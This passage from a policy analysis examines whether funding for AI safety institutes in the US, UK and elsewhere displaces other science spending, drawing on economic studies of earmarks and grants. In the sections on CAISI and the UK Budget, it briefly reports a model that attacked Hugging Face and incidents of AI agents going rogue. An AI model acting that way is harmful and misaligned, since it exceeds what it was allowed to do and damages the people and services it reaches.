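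AI is the only laboratory line with a programme increase. NIST adds $0.9 million to the line for inflation and $16.1 million for CAISI, raising the centre's funding from $11 million to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of new models from the United States and abroad, and $5 million for research on evaluations and their publication.

The figures for CAISI differ slightly between sources. Gates and Szakal describe the centre growing from $11 million to $28 million, apparently because they include the inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. The $27 million in the formal submission is the better figure. In its briefing, the House Science Committee calls the $11 million for testing a "base", mistaking part of the increase for the centre's existing budget, which is the same size. The $1 million gap between NIST's $11 million and the $10 million that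 FedScoop reports for 2026 is harder to explain. NIST may count some related AI work that Congress did not include in its $10 million.

NIST measures cuts against each line's 2026 amount plus inflation. On that basis, nine laboratory activities lose a total of $145.1 million, including $52.9 million from fundamental and applied metrology, $29.5 million from quantum science and $20.4 million from biotechnology. NIST's summary table gives a total reduction of $129.0 million because it subtracts the increase for AI, so that figure understates the cuts to other work by the amount that CAISI gains.

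The cuts would remove no staff positions from the laboratories. Of the $29.5 million cut from quantum science, $12.3 million would come from grants, $4.6 million from research and development contracts, and most of the rest from services, supplies and equipment. Universities and companies that do quantum research for NIST would therefore bear much of the loss. The increase for CAISI includes only $0.8 million for grants and $3.0 million for research contracts, so few of those researchers could expect to replace their income by moving into AI evaluation.

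### How much of the cuts the AI increase can explain

The cuts to other laboratory lines are nine times as large as the increase for CAISI. Even if the whole increase came from those lines, it would account for only 11 per cent of their losses. They would have lost the other 89 per cent anyway, because the administration asked for a smaller laboratory budget.

The formula for ceilings in the previous section also works for a single account. If each dollar of the CAISI increase raises the laboratory total by *r* dollars, the increase takes $16.1 million × (1 − *r*) from the other lines. If *r* is zero, the total would have been $729.2 million even without the increase, and the other lines lose the full $16.1 million. Divided in proportion to the cuts, that is $5.8 million from fundamental and applied metrology, $3.3 million from quantum science, $2.3 million from biotechnology and $4.7 million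 from the rest. If *r* is one, the administration would have asked for $16.1 million less if it had not wanted to expand CAISI, so the increase takes nothing from the other lines.

The published request does not show which is closer to the truth. NIST says the cuts in quantum science and biotechnology will save money and let it "invest in core measurement science efforts" that match its priorities in emerging technologies. This is weak evidence that the cuts pay for CAISI. AI is one of those technologies, but NIST uses the same wording for both lines, and the request also cuts $52.9 million from core measurement science itself.

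Other comparisons suggest that most of the cuts had causes unrelated to CAISI. Core metrology lost $57 million in fiscal 2026, when CAISI did not grow, according to FedScoop's figures. The 2027 request for quantum is $62.0 million, the same as the 2025 amount, so the administration may have wanted only to undo the 2026 increase. It also proposed large cuts to maintenance and to the manufacturing programme, which are in different accounts. A general preference for a smaller NIST would explain all of these cuts.

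None of this shows that *r* is one. When one budget line rises and another falls in the same year, displacement could be full, partial or absent. The administration may have given the Commerce Department a fixed target for NIST's laboratories and left officials to fit the CAISI increase inside it. In that case, the increase would fully displace other spending at that level, even though it explains little of the total cut. An analyst would need to know what the officials would have requested without the CAISI increase. The most helpful evidence would be earlier drafts of the request and testimony from someone who took part in the negotiations.

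The tables give more evidence about displacement within NIST's AI budget. Subtracting CAISI's $11 million from the inflation-adjusted AI line for 2026 leaves $45.9 million for other AI work. Subtracting its $27.1 million from the 2027 request leaves the same amount. The administration therefore does not propose to pay for CAISI by cutting NIST's other AI research, and the measured displacement rate inside the AI line is zero. But if the administration had refused the $16.1 million increase, NIST might have moved some of that research money to CAISI. In that case, part of the increase would protect other AI research instead of adding to testing.

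In fiscal 2026, congressionally directed projects added $405 million to the account that pays for the laboratories, while the laboratories lost $13 million. These two figures alone do not show that the projects displaced laboratory research. If each project dollar had taken a dollar from the laboratories, they would have lost nearly half their budget. Almost all the project money must have come from elsewhere under the bill's ceiling, or from a ceiling that rose to make room for it. The $13 million cut may have helped fund the projects, or it may have been unrelated to them.

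### What Congress has proposed for the centre

The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the cut from 2026 at $119 million. The bill keeps the $175 million manufacturing programme that the administration wanted to end, and adds $274.6 million of congressionally directed projects to the research account. It would give NIST $1.3 billion in total, but only $1.025 billion of that is for regular programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary lists a total of $1.1 billion for NIST but does not divide it between projects and laboratories, so it is unclear whether the lower total means less for research.

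Neither the House nor the Senate headline figures include an amount for CAISI. Gates and Szakal's table of the House bill does not break down the laboratory total, and the Senate summary gives only a total for NIST as a whole. The centre's share affects the other lines, but less than the size of the laboratory account does. Under the House total, if NIST's AI work received the full $73.0 million in the request, the other lines would have $652.4 million, or $135.5 million less than in 2026. If AI stayed at $56.0 million, they would have $669.4 million and lose $118.5 million. Refusing the AI increase would therefore reduce their losses by an eighth. Until Congress passes a full-year bill, the continuing resolution leaves CAISI at roughly its 2026 level.

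A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law. The House science committee approved the bill, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The vote was unanimous. FedScoop says the bill "provides $20 million" a year, but it would only authorise that sum, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill had gone no further by late July, when the committee questioned the White House's science adviser about the centre.

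At the committee's June meeting, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. In July Obernolte repeated that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year, citing OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, agreed that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" but did not name a sum.

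The $20 million authorisation is twice what CAISI received for 2026, by FedScoop's count, but $7 million less than the administration has requested for 2027. Passing the bill would therefore not by itself show that Congress had moved more money to AI testing. House rules generally allow a member to object to an appropriation above its authorised amount, though the House often waives them, so a low authorisation could make the larger request slightly harder to fund. An advocate who helped to pass H.R. 9363 could claim credit for the full $20 million a year only if appropriators would otherwise have given the centre nothing, and they had funded it for three years before the bill existed.

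If Congress appropriated $100 million for CAISI and the laboratory total stayed at the $729.2 million that the administration requested, CAISI would take 14 per cent of that total. NIST's other lines would lose $73 million more than they already would under the request, a sum larger than the entire quantum budget. Appropriators could absorb a $16 million increase by trimming grants and equipment across several fields, but a $73 million one would probably force them to either close programmes or find a larger total. It is therefore less safe to assume a fixed total under Obernolte's figure than under the administration's.

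## United Kingdom and elsewhere: safety institutes inside science budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI, with almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Until July 2026 it was part of DSIT and funded from its science budget, accounting for about 0.4 per cent of the research money planned for the four years from April 2026.

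### The first £100 million

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. In April 2023, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* announced £100 million of "initial start-up funding" for it. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the press release on the appointment of its chair, mentioned the same £100 million again, so adding the two figures would count it twice. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025.

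According to the April announcement, the £100 million for the taskforce was separate from, and additional to, about £900 million for computing. insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) reports that the larger sum was for an "exascale" supercomputer and a dedicated AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. The announcement's wording does not establish whether the Treasury paid the £100 million from its reserve, raised DSIT's limit in a new settlement, or told DSIT to find the money in its existing budget. Only in the last case would other science and technology programmes have borne the whole cost.

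If the taskforce was funded by a claim on the Treasury's reserve, the claim should appear as an addition from the Treasury in DSIT's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Supplementary Estimates Memoranda 2023-24* (2024), since departments use these documents to explain changes to their spending limits during the year. A missing entry would be weaker evidence that DSIT paid, because ministers announced the money in the first month of the financial year, early enough for the Treasury to have included it in DSIT's original budget. An estimate of what the first £100 million displaced should allow for all of these possibilities.

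### Why the institute looks new in 2025–26

DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* lists £69.0 million for the institute that year and nothing for the year before, on the grounds that it "was established at the start of 2025-26". But the institute already had a team of scientists in February 2025, when Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a Commons committee about its change of name. DSIT must have recorded the institute's earlier costs elsewhere, so the estimate does not show that the whole £69 million was new spending.

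One candidate is the group of smaller research programmes that DSIT lists as "other". DSIT spent £624 million on them in 2024–25 and initially allocated them £571 million for 2025–26. The £53 million drop is close to the £66 million that DSIT first gave the institute, which is consistent with DSIT having moved the institute from this group to its own line. But the group contains many programmes, so the drop may have had other causes. The institute's earlier costs may also have counted as day-to-day spending rather than research.

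The rise from £66 million to £69 million during the year probably came out of DSIT's existing budget. The Treasury raised DSIT's spending limits for some purposes, including £141 million of capital for an investment in the satellite operator Eutelsat, but the institute is not among the listed additions. DSIT may have used money that another programme could not spend in time, since it says it reallocated "headroom" to other research programmes that year.

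What such a transfer displaces depends on what would otherwise have happened to the unspent money. In previous years underspends went back to the Treasury, according to *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) by the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for British research. CaSE suggests that DSIT's more flexible approach could let the department keep them. If the £3 million would otherwise have gone back, no science programme lost money through the transfer, and the cost fell on other public spending or on borrowing.

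### A flat budget to 2030

In its October 2025 plan, DSIT gave the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the four years to 2029–30. According to a footnote, the money will "maintain current operations". The institute is the only item in the plan with the same figure in all four years. Over that period, the annual budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, grows from £9.2 billion to nearly £10 billion, and that of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency from £220 million to £400 million.

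A flat cash budget buys less each year as prices and salaries rise. If inflation ran at 2 per cent, the £60 million for 2029–30 would buy as much as £56.5 million in 2026–27. The £60 million is also 9 per cent below the institute's original allocation for 2025–26.

Ministers had presented the money differently at the June 2025 Spending Review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that they listed the £240 million as part of £2 billion to carry out the government's AI action plan. Whether the £240 million was an increase depends on what the institute would have received otherwise.

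| Assumed baseline, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Baseline total | £240 million compared with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| The institute closes in March 2026 | £0 | +£240 million |
| £66 million a year in cash | £264 million | −£24 million |
| £66 million rising by 2% a year from 2025–26 | £277 million | −£37 million |

The first row is right only if ministers would otherwise have closed the institute. That is unlikely, since it has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). A campaigner who claims to have won £240 million at the Spending Review is assuming the institute would have closed without that money.

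The £60 million a year was also less secure than an earmark in an American statute. Parliament votes on DSIT's overall limits, not the institute's budget, and DSIT describes its research figures as context rather than a firm commitment. The ring fences in its 2025–26 estimate covered depreciation and "financial transactions", such as loans and investments, but not the institute. DSIT was still discussing new ring fences with the Treasury. Without one for the institute, DSIT could have used its general right to move research money between programmes to cut the institute's budget as well as add to it.

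The plan gave the institute £6 million a year less than in 2025–26, so compared with that year, the institute's budget freed money for other programmes even though DSIT's research total was fixed.

Displacement can also happen inside the institute. In his February 2025 letter, Kyle announced a new team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. Unless someone else pays for that team, the institute will have less for its other research under a flat budget. That is no loss to someone who values work on AI-enabled fraud as highly as work on loss of control over advanced systems, but a donor who cares mainly about loss of control should not count the whole £60 million as spending on it.

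### The computing projects withdrawn in 2024

In August 2024, the new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects inherited from the Conservatives: £800 million for the exascale supercomputer planned for Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. The institute survived, but that does not by itself show that the cuts paid for it.

The sums are too different for that to be the main explanation. The taskforce's original £100 million was 8 per cent of the £1.3 billion the government withdrew, and at £66 million a year the institute would need almost 20 years to spend that much. The dates don't fit well either. In 2023, more than a year before the withdrawal, the Conservatives announced the £900 million for computing and the £100 million for the taskforce as separate sums, within weeks of each other. The £240 million came ten months after the withdrawal.

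In August 2024, ministers explained the withdrawal by saying that their predecessors had promised the projects without funding them. If that is true, there was no computing budget to redirect to the institute, and the cancellation displaced nothing. If it is false, £1.3 billion went to other uses, and the institute could have absorbed only a small part of it. The ministers' explanation is evidence against displacement, whereas an official statement that they had cancelled the computers to keep the institute would have been good evidence for it.

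A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. DSIT had to choose what to protect in 2024, and it could have closed the institute and spent the money on computing. At the 2025–26 rate, that would have freed about a twentieth of £1.3 billion each year, too little to save the Edinburgh machine but enough for some smaller purchases.

DSIT's total research budget doesn't help to settle the matter, because it can change for other reasons by several times the institute's entire budget. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the technology secretary said a week after the October 2024 Budget that the total would rise by 8.5 per cent in real terms, but that doesn't show there was room for the computers. DSIT's later estimate shows research spending rising by £865 million between 2024–25 and 2025–26, while its payments to European Union programmes rose by £992 million, because 2024–25 had included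 only part of a year's costs. All other research spending fell by £128 million, and that fall also reflects the timing of payments to universities.

The government later restored most of the computing it had withdrawn. The June 2025 Spending Review included up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. The same review included the institute's £240 million, so the government did not have to choose between them. Researchers still lost time while the projects were on hold, and the restored projects may differ from the originals, but neither loss is clearly connected to the institute.

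Other public spending on AI has grown too. UKRI committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, its largest single area of investment, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is almost seven times the institute's planned budget for the same period. The institute therefore hasn't caused a visible fall in other AI spending, though that spending might have been up to £60 million a year higher without it.

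### A new department and another £120 million

In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and UKRI to a new business and science department. A minister confirmed that UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion, the amount in DSIT's plan for 2026–27, so the reorganisation itself did not cut UKRI's budget.

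The reorganisation changes what a future increase would displace. While the institute was in DSIT, an increase without new Treasury money would have come from research, broadband or the department's other programmes. It would now have to come from the budget of the prime minister's office. The move is also likely to create a misleading break in the spending tables, because the science budget will fall by the institute's share even though nobody has cut anything. When DSIT took over cyber security teams from the Cabinet Office in 2025, it avoided such a break by restating its figures for earlier years as if the teams had always been there.

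In October 2026, four days before his Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute, its first large increase since the Spending Review (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say which years the money would cover or where it would come from, although it did specify that £23 million for a new AI economics institute would cover three years. If the £120 million were spread over the three years from April 2027, the institute's annual funding would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

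If the institute receives the full £120 million by March 2030 on top of the planned £240 million, its four-year total will be £360 million. Assuming 2 per cent inflation, £37 million of the increase restores the real value of its 2025–26 budget, and the other £83 million pays for growth. That split helps in judging how much more the institute can do than before. Displacement is better measured against the plan as it stood before the announcement. Compared with that plan, the institute gains the full £120 million, unless it would have received smaller additions during those years anyway.

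Whether total public spending also rises is a separate question. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, describes the Budget's AI security money as new and its quantum money as repackaged. This is some evidence that the AI security money was not simply relabelled, but techUK is not neutral, since it had asked for more money for the institute and calls the increase "a welcome win".

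Other AI security funding rose at the same time. techUK counted more than £415 million for AI security in the package, including £165 million for protection against biological threats. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The government thus did not visibly cut other AI security work to pay for the institute's £120 million. But the new unit may take on investigations that the institute would otherwise have done, in which case some of the £40 million would replace the institute's work instead of adding to it.

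Two documents would show where the money came from. Comparing the Budget's table of departmental limits with the limits from the 2025 Spending Review would show whether the Treasury raised the total for the institute's new department. The next supplementary estimate should list any additions from the Treasury, as DSIT's did for Eutelsat. If the department's limit hasn't risen by the institute's share of the £120 million, the department has had to take the rest from its other spending.

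The techUK claim also shows that a budget decision can easily have several causes. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, links the package to growing alarm over security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Ministers might well have increased the institute's budget after those incidents even if techUK had never asked.

### Canada, Australia and the European Commission

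Canada announced its AI safety institute in April 2024 as part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, most of it for computing. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, puts the institute's share at about A$50 million over five years. Neither figure establishes whether the money was new or reallocated. The government announced safety and computing together, so the package gives no sign that one replaced the other. Canadian budget tables often subtract money that a department already had from the cost of a new measure. Such a deduction beside the institute's entry would be direct evidence of reallocation.

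ADM+S compares this with about A$460 million for the British institute, A$29.4 million over four years for Australia's and A$11 million a year for Singapore's. These figures cover different periods, but the annual amounts are roughly A$115 million for Britain, A$11 million for Singapore, A$10 million for Canada and A$7 million for Australia. Before the Australian figure was public, Australia's industry minister, Ayres, promised that the institute would be "fully funded" through the government's mid-year budget update. The government could have kept that promise with new money or by cutting another programme.

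At the European Commission, the question is mainly about staff. The Commission created its AI Office in 2024 inside the directorate-general for digital policy, which already had officials working on AI. A count of the office's staff would therefore include some officials transferred from within the directorate-general. Their transfer adds no capacity to the Commission, though it may concentrate their time on AI regulation. Until someone counts new hires and transferred officials separately, the office's existence is not evidence of either new money or reallocation.

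The financial statement that the Commission attached to its proposal for the EU's AI Act is the natural starting point, because these statements distinguish redeployed staff from additional posts. The annual list of permanent and temporary posts in the EU budget is a further check, but it omits contract staff, whom the Commission can pay from programme budgets. If the AI Office hired a specialist on such a contract, the number of listed posts would stay the same, and the salary could come out of money meant for digital grants.

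## What happens to earmarked money: evidence from public finance

Budget tables don't show what a government would have spent without an earmark. Economists have tried to estimate this for other kinds of public money, mostly grants from national governments to states, towns and school districts. The most convincing studies compare places that received different amounts for reasons unrelated to how much they wanted to spend, and use the places that received less as the baseline.

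### The prediction and the flypaper effect

Suppose the people of a town earn $100 million a year and choose to spend 5 per cent of it, $5 million, on public services through local taxes. They would also spend 5 cents of any extra dollar on services. The national government then gives the town $1 million for services. The town is now as well off as if its people had earned $101 million, so they want $5.05 million of services. The council can provide that by spending the whole grant on services and cutting local taxes by $950,000. Each grant dollar then adds 5 cents to spending on services, as a dollar of extra income would have, and the displacement rate is 95 per cent.

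Inman (2008), in *The Flypaper Effect*, derives an even lower figure for most towns. The voter whose support decides the budget usually has a smaller tax base than the average resident, and so gets a below-average share of any tax cut. If that share is 80 per cent of the average, a grant of one dollar per resident should raise services by only 4 cents per resident.

In the late 1960s, the economists James Henderson and Edward Gramlich found that an extra dollar of personal income raised local government spending by 2 to 5 cents, as expected, but an extra dollar of grants raised it by between 30 cents and a full dollar. Gramlich's colleague Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect, because the money seemed to stick where it hit. By 2008, Inman had counted some 3,500 papers on it. Crowley and Hoffer (2012), in *Dedicating Tax Revenue*, put most estimates between 30 and 70 cents, with a median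 of about 45.

A flypaper effect can occur alongside a lot of displacement. The effect exists whenever a grant raises spending by more than an equal rise in income would, so a study can report a strong flypaper effect and a displacement rate above one half from the same numbers. At the median, the invented town would spend $450,000 more on services in total and $550,000 less of its own money.

### Why the money might stick

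Inman sorts the explanations for the flypaper effect into four groups. The first is that researchers misread their data. Matching grants pay a share of whatever the recipient government spends on a service, which makes the service cheaper for it, so they should raise spending more than a fixed sum would. Some researchers recorded matching grants as fixed sums and so overestimated how much fixed grants raise spending. But the flypaper effect remains in studies that classify the grants correctly.

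The second explanation is faulty estimation. For instance, richer residents may volunteer more, so their town needs fewer paid staff, which makes the measured effect of income on public spending too low. Inman shows that correcting such errors can't close the gap between the effects of income and grants. American state and local governments together spent at most 15 per cent of income between 1970 and 2008. If people do not want these services to grow faster than their incomes, an extra dollar of income can raise spending by no more than 15 cents, and most estimates for grants are higher than that.

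The third group of explanations concerns what voters notice. Voters may mistake a fixed grant for a lower price of public services, but when researchers tested this, spending moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Voters may also not know about the grant, which would let officials who want large budgets spend all of it. Evidence from Oregon school districts fits this explanation. But in New York, only districts with more than 20,000 pupils spent the whole grant, while in smaller districts grants and income had about the same effect on spending. Finally, voters may keep public and private money in separate mental accounts and leave the public money to officials. Inman rejects a strict version of this explanation because people in small districts presumably have mental accounts too.

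He favours the fourth explanation, politics. Citizens cannot write a contract that specifies how their representatives spend every dollar, and they have less control over a large government than a small one. That would explain the pattern in New York.

The effect can also occur without politics. Alekseev, Alm and colleagues (2020), in *Experiments on the Fly*, produced it in a laboratory with 155 participants in groups of five. Each participant received 100 points and proposed how much the group should spend on a shared good. The group adopted the median proposal and everyone paid an equal share. In some rounds the experimenters gave each member another 40 points of income. In others they added a 200-point grant to whatever the group had decided to spend. The two were worth the same, so a group that recognised this would have contributed 200 points less with the grant than with the extra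 income, and total spending would have been equal. Instead, total spending was 124 points higher with the grant, which means about 62 per cent of the grant added to spending.

The experiment had no lobbyists, no officials with an agenda and no uncertainty about who had asked for the grant. Alekseev and colleagues conclude that mental accounting and similar habits of thought best explain the result. They also found that groups spent more when they voted on changes from the previous round than on the whole amount. Agencies usually budget by changes too, which is some reason to expect managers to leave an existing programme's budget unchanged when an earmark arrives. However, the participants earned about $31.50 each for a short session, and an agency's finance staff have far more time and reason to notice that they could move money.

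### Highway grants: the same data, opposite answers

Grants often go to governments that already wanted to spend. *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck* (Knight 2000) gives the example of Boston's Big Dig, a project to put an elevated highway underground. Massachusetts drew up the plan in 1983, and House Speaker Tip O'Neill, a Massachusetts congressman, secured federal money for it in 1985. Federal highway grants to the state and its highway spending then rose together. A simple comparison would suggest that the grants caused the spending, although the state's wish for the project led to both.

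In Knight's model of Congress, this problem is general. A committee chair who wants to pass a grants budget needs votes from a majority of states and tries to win them with as little grant money as possible. A state that values roads will accept road money almost as readily as cash, while one with little interest in roads wants extra compensation for having its taxes returned with conditions attached. The chair therefore seeks votes from the states that value roads, so the grants go where road spending would have been high anyway.

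To get around this, Knight (2002), in *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending*, looked only at differences in grants that came from a state's power in Congress, such as its seats on the transport committees and how long its members had served. A state whose congressman gains seniority gets more road money without having become keener on roads. Knight found that between 1983 and 1997, states cut their own highway spending by 88 cents for each dollar of federal grants, so total spending rose by only 12 cents.

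This result was influential, and the Congressional Budget Office came to assume more displacement when it assessed federal grants. The estimate was also imprecise. Leduc and Wilson (2022), in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, repeated the calculation with Knight's data, and their standard error implies a range from a fall of about 70 cents to a rise of about 94, which rules out full additionality but little else.

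The estimate also depended on how Knight set up the comparison. When Leduc and Wilson allowed for national events that affect every state in the same year, such as a recession, the estimated increase in highway spending per grant dollar rose from almost nothing to about 54 cents. When they extended the data to 2018, it rose to more than $1.50. They then predicted grants using the amounts that federal formulas assign to each state, instead of political power, which predicts grants poorly. The formulas use mostly three-year-old data, such as miles of interstate highway, so a state cannot raise its grant by deciding to build more this year. With this better predictor, a dollar of grants raised highway spending by $1.17.

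Knight had pointed out that powerful members of Congress could have written the formulas to suit their states. Leduc and Wilson reasonably reply that the formulas have changed little while power in Congress has shifted. Their estimate is the better guide to recent highway grants.

They also tracked grants and spending over a longer period. Grant increases tend to continue, and an extra grant dollar this year comes with slightly more than $2 in grants over five years. They found $1.30 of highway spending per grant dollar when they totaled both over six years. The figure was higher in states with large savings, which may have been under less pressure to use the money elsewhere. In an earlier study of the 2009 stimulus, they found that states spent nearly the full amount of their highway grants in the first year and roughly $2 per grant dollar between 2009 and 2011. They warn that the recession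 and the stimulus were unusual.

Matching rules may explain why the ordinary grants raised spending by more than their value. The federal government usually pays 80 per cent of the cost of a highway project, so a state that adds $20 of new money to every $80 of grants spends $1.25 per grant dollar, close to what Leduc and Wilson measured. Matching rules cannot explain the stimulus result, because Congress let states use that money without a match.

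### School grants: a full effect that disappears

A grant's first-year effect can be a poor guide to its lasting effect. Inman describes a 2004 study by Nora Gordon of Title I, a federal programme for schools with many poor pupils. The programme's formula depends on census figures, so each new census abruptly changed what districts received, regardless of their own plans. In the first year, districts raised school spending by a dollar for each extra dollar of aid. After three years the effect had disappeared, and most of the money had gone back to residents through lower local taxes.

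A district sets its taxes and hires its teachers before it knows exactly how much aid it will receive, so it can do little to offset an unexpected amount in the first year. By the third year it has had several budgets to adjust. An evaluator who stopped after one year would have reported a displacement rate of zero, even though the rate was moving towards one, or full displacement.

In two other cases, Inman reports that the increase in spending lasted. Helen Ladd found that state governments spent 40 cents of each dollar of the windfall they received after the federal tax reform of 1986, compared with 3 cents of each dollar of residents' income. Matz Dahlberg and colleagues studied a Swedish rule that gave extra money to municipalities that had lost more than 2 per cent of their people through migration over ten years. They compared municipalities just above and just below that threshold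 and found that spending rose by the full amount of the grant, with no cut in local taxes.

The Swedish result fits poorly with his argument about large governments, since many shrinking municipalities are small. Councils that have been losing residents may have a backlog of services they want to restore, in which case a grant to a growing town would raise spending by less.

### When a lobby wins the money

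In November 1998, American tobacco companies settled lawsuits with 46 states by agreeing to pay them billions of dollars a year indefinitely. The states could spend the money on anything, but anti-smoking groups, which had helped with many of the lawsuits, wanted it to go to tobacco control (programmes that prevent smoking or help people quit). *Special Interest Groups and the Allocation of Public Funds* (Singhal, 2006) uses the settlement to test whether governments spend money differently when an interest group has helped them get it.

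Before the settlement payments began, only five of the 46 states had substantial tobacco control programmes, and the rest spent almost nothing. Median spending then rose from zero to $2.30 per resident. States spent 20 cents more on these programmes for each additional settlement dollar they received, while extra income of other kinds had no effect. The rate was still 16 cents in fiscal 2004, the fifth year of payments.

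Twenty cents is less than most flypaper estimates, but the settlement brought states an average of about $22 per resident a year, which Singhal thinks was far more than tobacco control could sensibly use. No law required states to spend any of the money on tobacco control, so legal compliance doesn't explain the 20 cents.

Singhal's explanation is that governments honour a lobby's wishes so that other lobbies will keep raising money for them. When a group raises money for its cause, the government can spend it as the group wants and get a benefit *c*, or spend it as it likes and get a larger benefit *d*. In a single exchange it would take *d*. But if it does that when there is a second round, other groups won't raise money for it and it gets nothing more. If it honours the first group's wishes, it gets *c* now and can take *d* in the second round, which is worth *δd* today, where *δ* is the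 weight the government puts on the future. Honouring the first group's wishes is therefore better if *c* + *δd* is greater than *d*, or *c*/*d* > 1 − *δ*. For example, if *d* is 10, *c* is 6 and *δ* is 0.9, the government gets 15 by honouring them and 10 by ignoring them.

The model implies that states where no lobby had done any work should have spent less on tobacco control. Spending rose by $1.41 per resident in the seven states that joined the final settlement without having sued, compared with $3.45 in the states that had sued. Singhal found no sign that the two groups had different preferences on tobacco control beforehand, but nearly every state was spending nothing then, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The larger increase may just reflect greater concern about smoking in the states that sued.

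The governor's party also mattered. States with Democratic governors spent 37 cents of each settlement dollar on tobacco control and those with Republican governors spent 5 cents, though Singhal advises caution because there were so few states. Another prediction that failed was that governments that care more about the future would spend more on the lobby's cause. The time left before the next election, which was used to measure this concern, made no difference, but Singhal suspects it is a poor measure.

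Singhal's study gives some reason to think that an earmark for AI safety is more likely to last if the groups that won it keep lobbying and have other things to offer the legislature. However, the money in the study came from companies and was not designated for a particular purpose. Money reserved in an appropriation has a legal purpose as well as a lobby supporting it.

### Taxes dedicated to a purpose

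A state that dedicates a tax to schools also decides how much else to spend on them, so it can offset its own earmark by cutting that other spending. Dedicated taxes therefore resemble a legislature's earmark for its own agency more closely than most grants do.

An early study by Richard Dye and Therese McGuire in 1992 found that earmarking money for education, highways or local governments had very limited effects on spending for those purposes. Crowley and Hoffer report that William Evans and Ping Zhang found a larger effect in 16 states that reserve lottery revenue for schools. Each extra dollar of lottery revenue raised school spending by 60 to 80 cents, much more than Irvine's argument about lotteries would suggest.

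How much an earmark itself adds depends on what would have happened without it. In states that did not reserve their lottery revenue for anything, an extra lottery dollar also raised school spending, by only 20 to 30 cents less than in states that reserved it for schools. Reserving the revenue therefore gained schools 20 to 30 cents per dollar if the lottery would have existed anyway, but the whole 60 to 80 cents if voters accepted the lottery only because it was for schools. Similarly, an advocate's campaign for AI testing may have brought an agency new money or only labeled money it would have received anyway.

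Crowley and Hoffer studied individual taxes in 49 states in 1988, 1993 and 2005. Of 15 pairings of a tax with a purpose, eight had no detectable effect on spending for that purpose, five raised it and two lowered it. For each dollar of sales tax dedicated to education, states spent 73 cents more on other things, and total spending rose by 96 cents. Crowley and Hoffer think that politicians use popular causes to win support for taxes that pay for a larger government. *Leviathan or Flypaper* (Afonso, 2015) examines the same two possibilities for local sales taxes reserved for transport.

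Some of the individual estimates are hard to believe. Each dollar of alcohol tax dedicated to education was estimated to raise education spending by $15, and each dollar of dedicated vehicle registration fees to raise aid to local governments by more than $8. The analysis adjusted for differences between regions but not between states, so these figures probably reflect lasting differences between states that dedicate a tax and those that do not. The same problem could hide a real effect for other pairings of taxes and spending. For the sales tax and education, the estimate was a gain of 23 cents per dollar, but the margin of error runs from a small loss to a gain of more than 50 cents, so "no detectable effect" does not mean full displacement.

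The estimate for personal income tax is more plausible. A dollar of income tax dedicated to education raised education spending by 56 cents, compared with 30 cents for a dollar of other state revenue. The difference of 26 or 27 cents is about the same as the effect of the label alone in the lottery studies.

### Aid that never enters the recipient's accounts

Feyzioglu and his co-authors found that governments often cut their own contributions to a sector when they received loans for it. Later research suggests that some of the displacement measured in aid studies comes from how the aid is recorded. Suppose a government spends $50 million a year on health, and a donor pays contractors $10 million directly to build clinics there. If the government changes nothing, health care gains the full $10 million. But the government's accounts still show $50 million, so a researcher who compares the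 aid with those accounts will wrongly conclude that all of it was displaced.

Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, distinguishes aid that passes through the government's budget from aid that the donor spends directly. If aid displaces no government spending, each dollar of the first kind should raise recorded spending by a dollar, while the second kind should leave it unchanged. For aid the donor spends directly, only a fall in recorded spending would be evidence of displacement.

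The distinction made a large difference in data on 108 countries from 1990 to 2003. When Van de Sijpe combined all the aid for a sector, a dollar of health aid appeared to raise government health spending by 26 cents, and education aid appeared to have no effect on education spending. About 70 per cent of the education aid was technical cooperation, such as foreign experts and scholarships, which donors mostly pay for directly. When analysed separately, technical cooperation had almost no effect on recorded spending in either sector, as one would expect if it displaced nothing. Aid to sector programmes, which usually goes through the budget, raised recorded spending by 84 cents per dollar in health and $1.21 in education.

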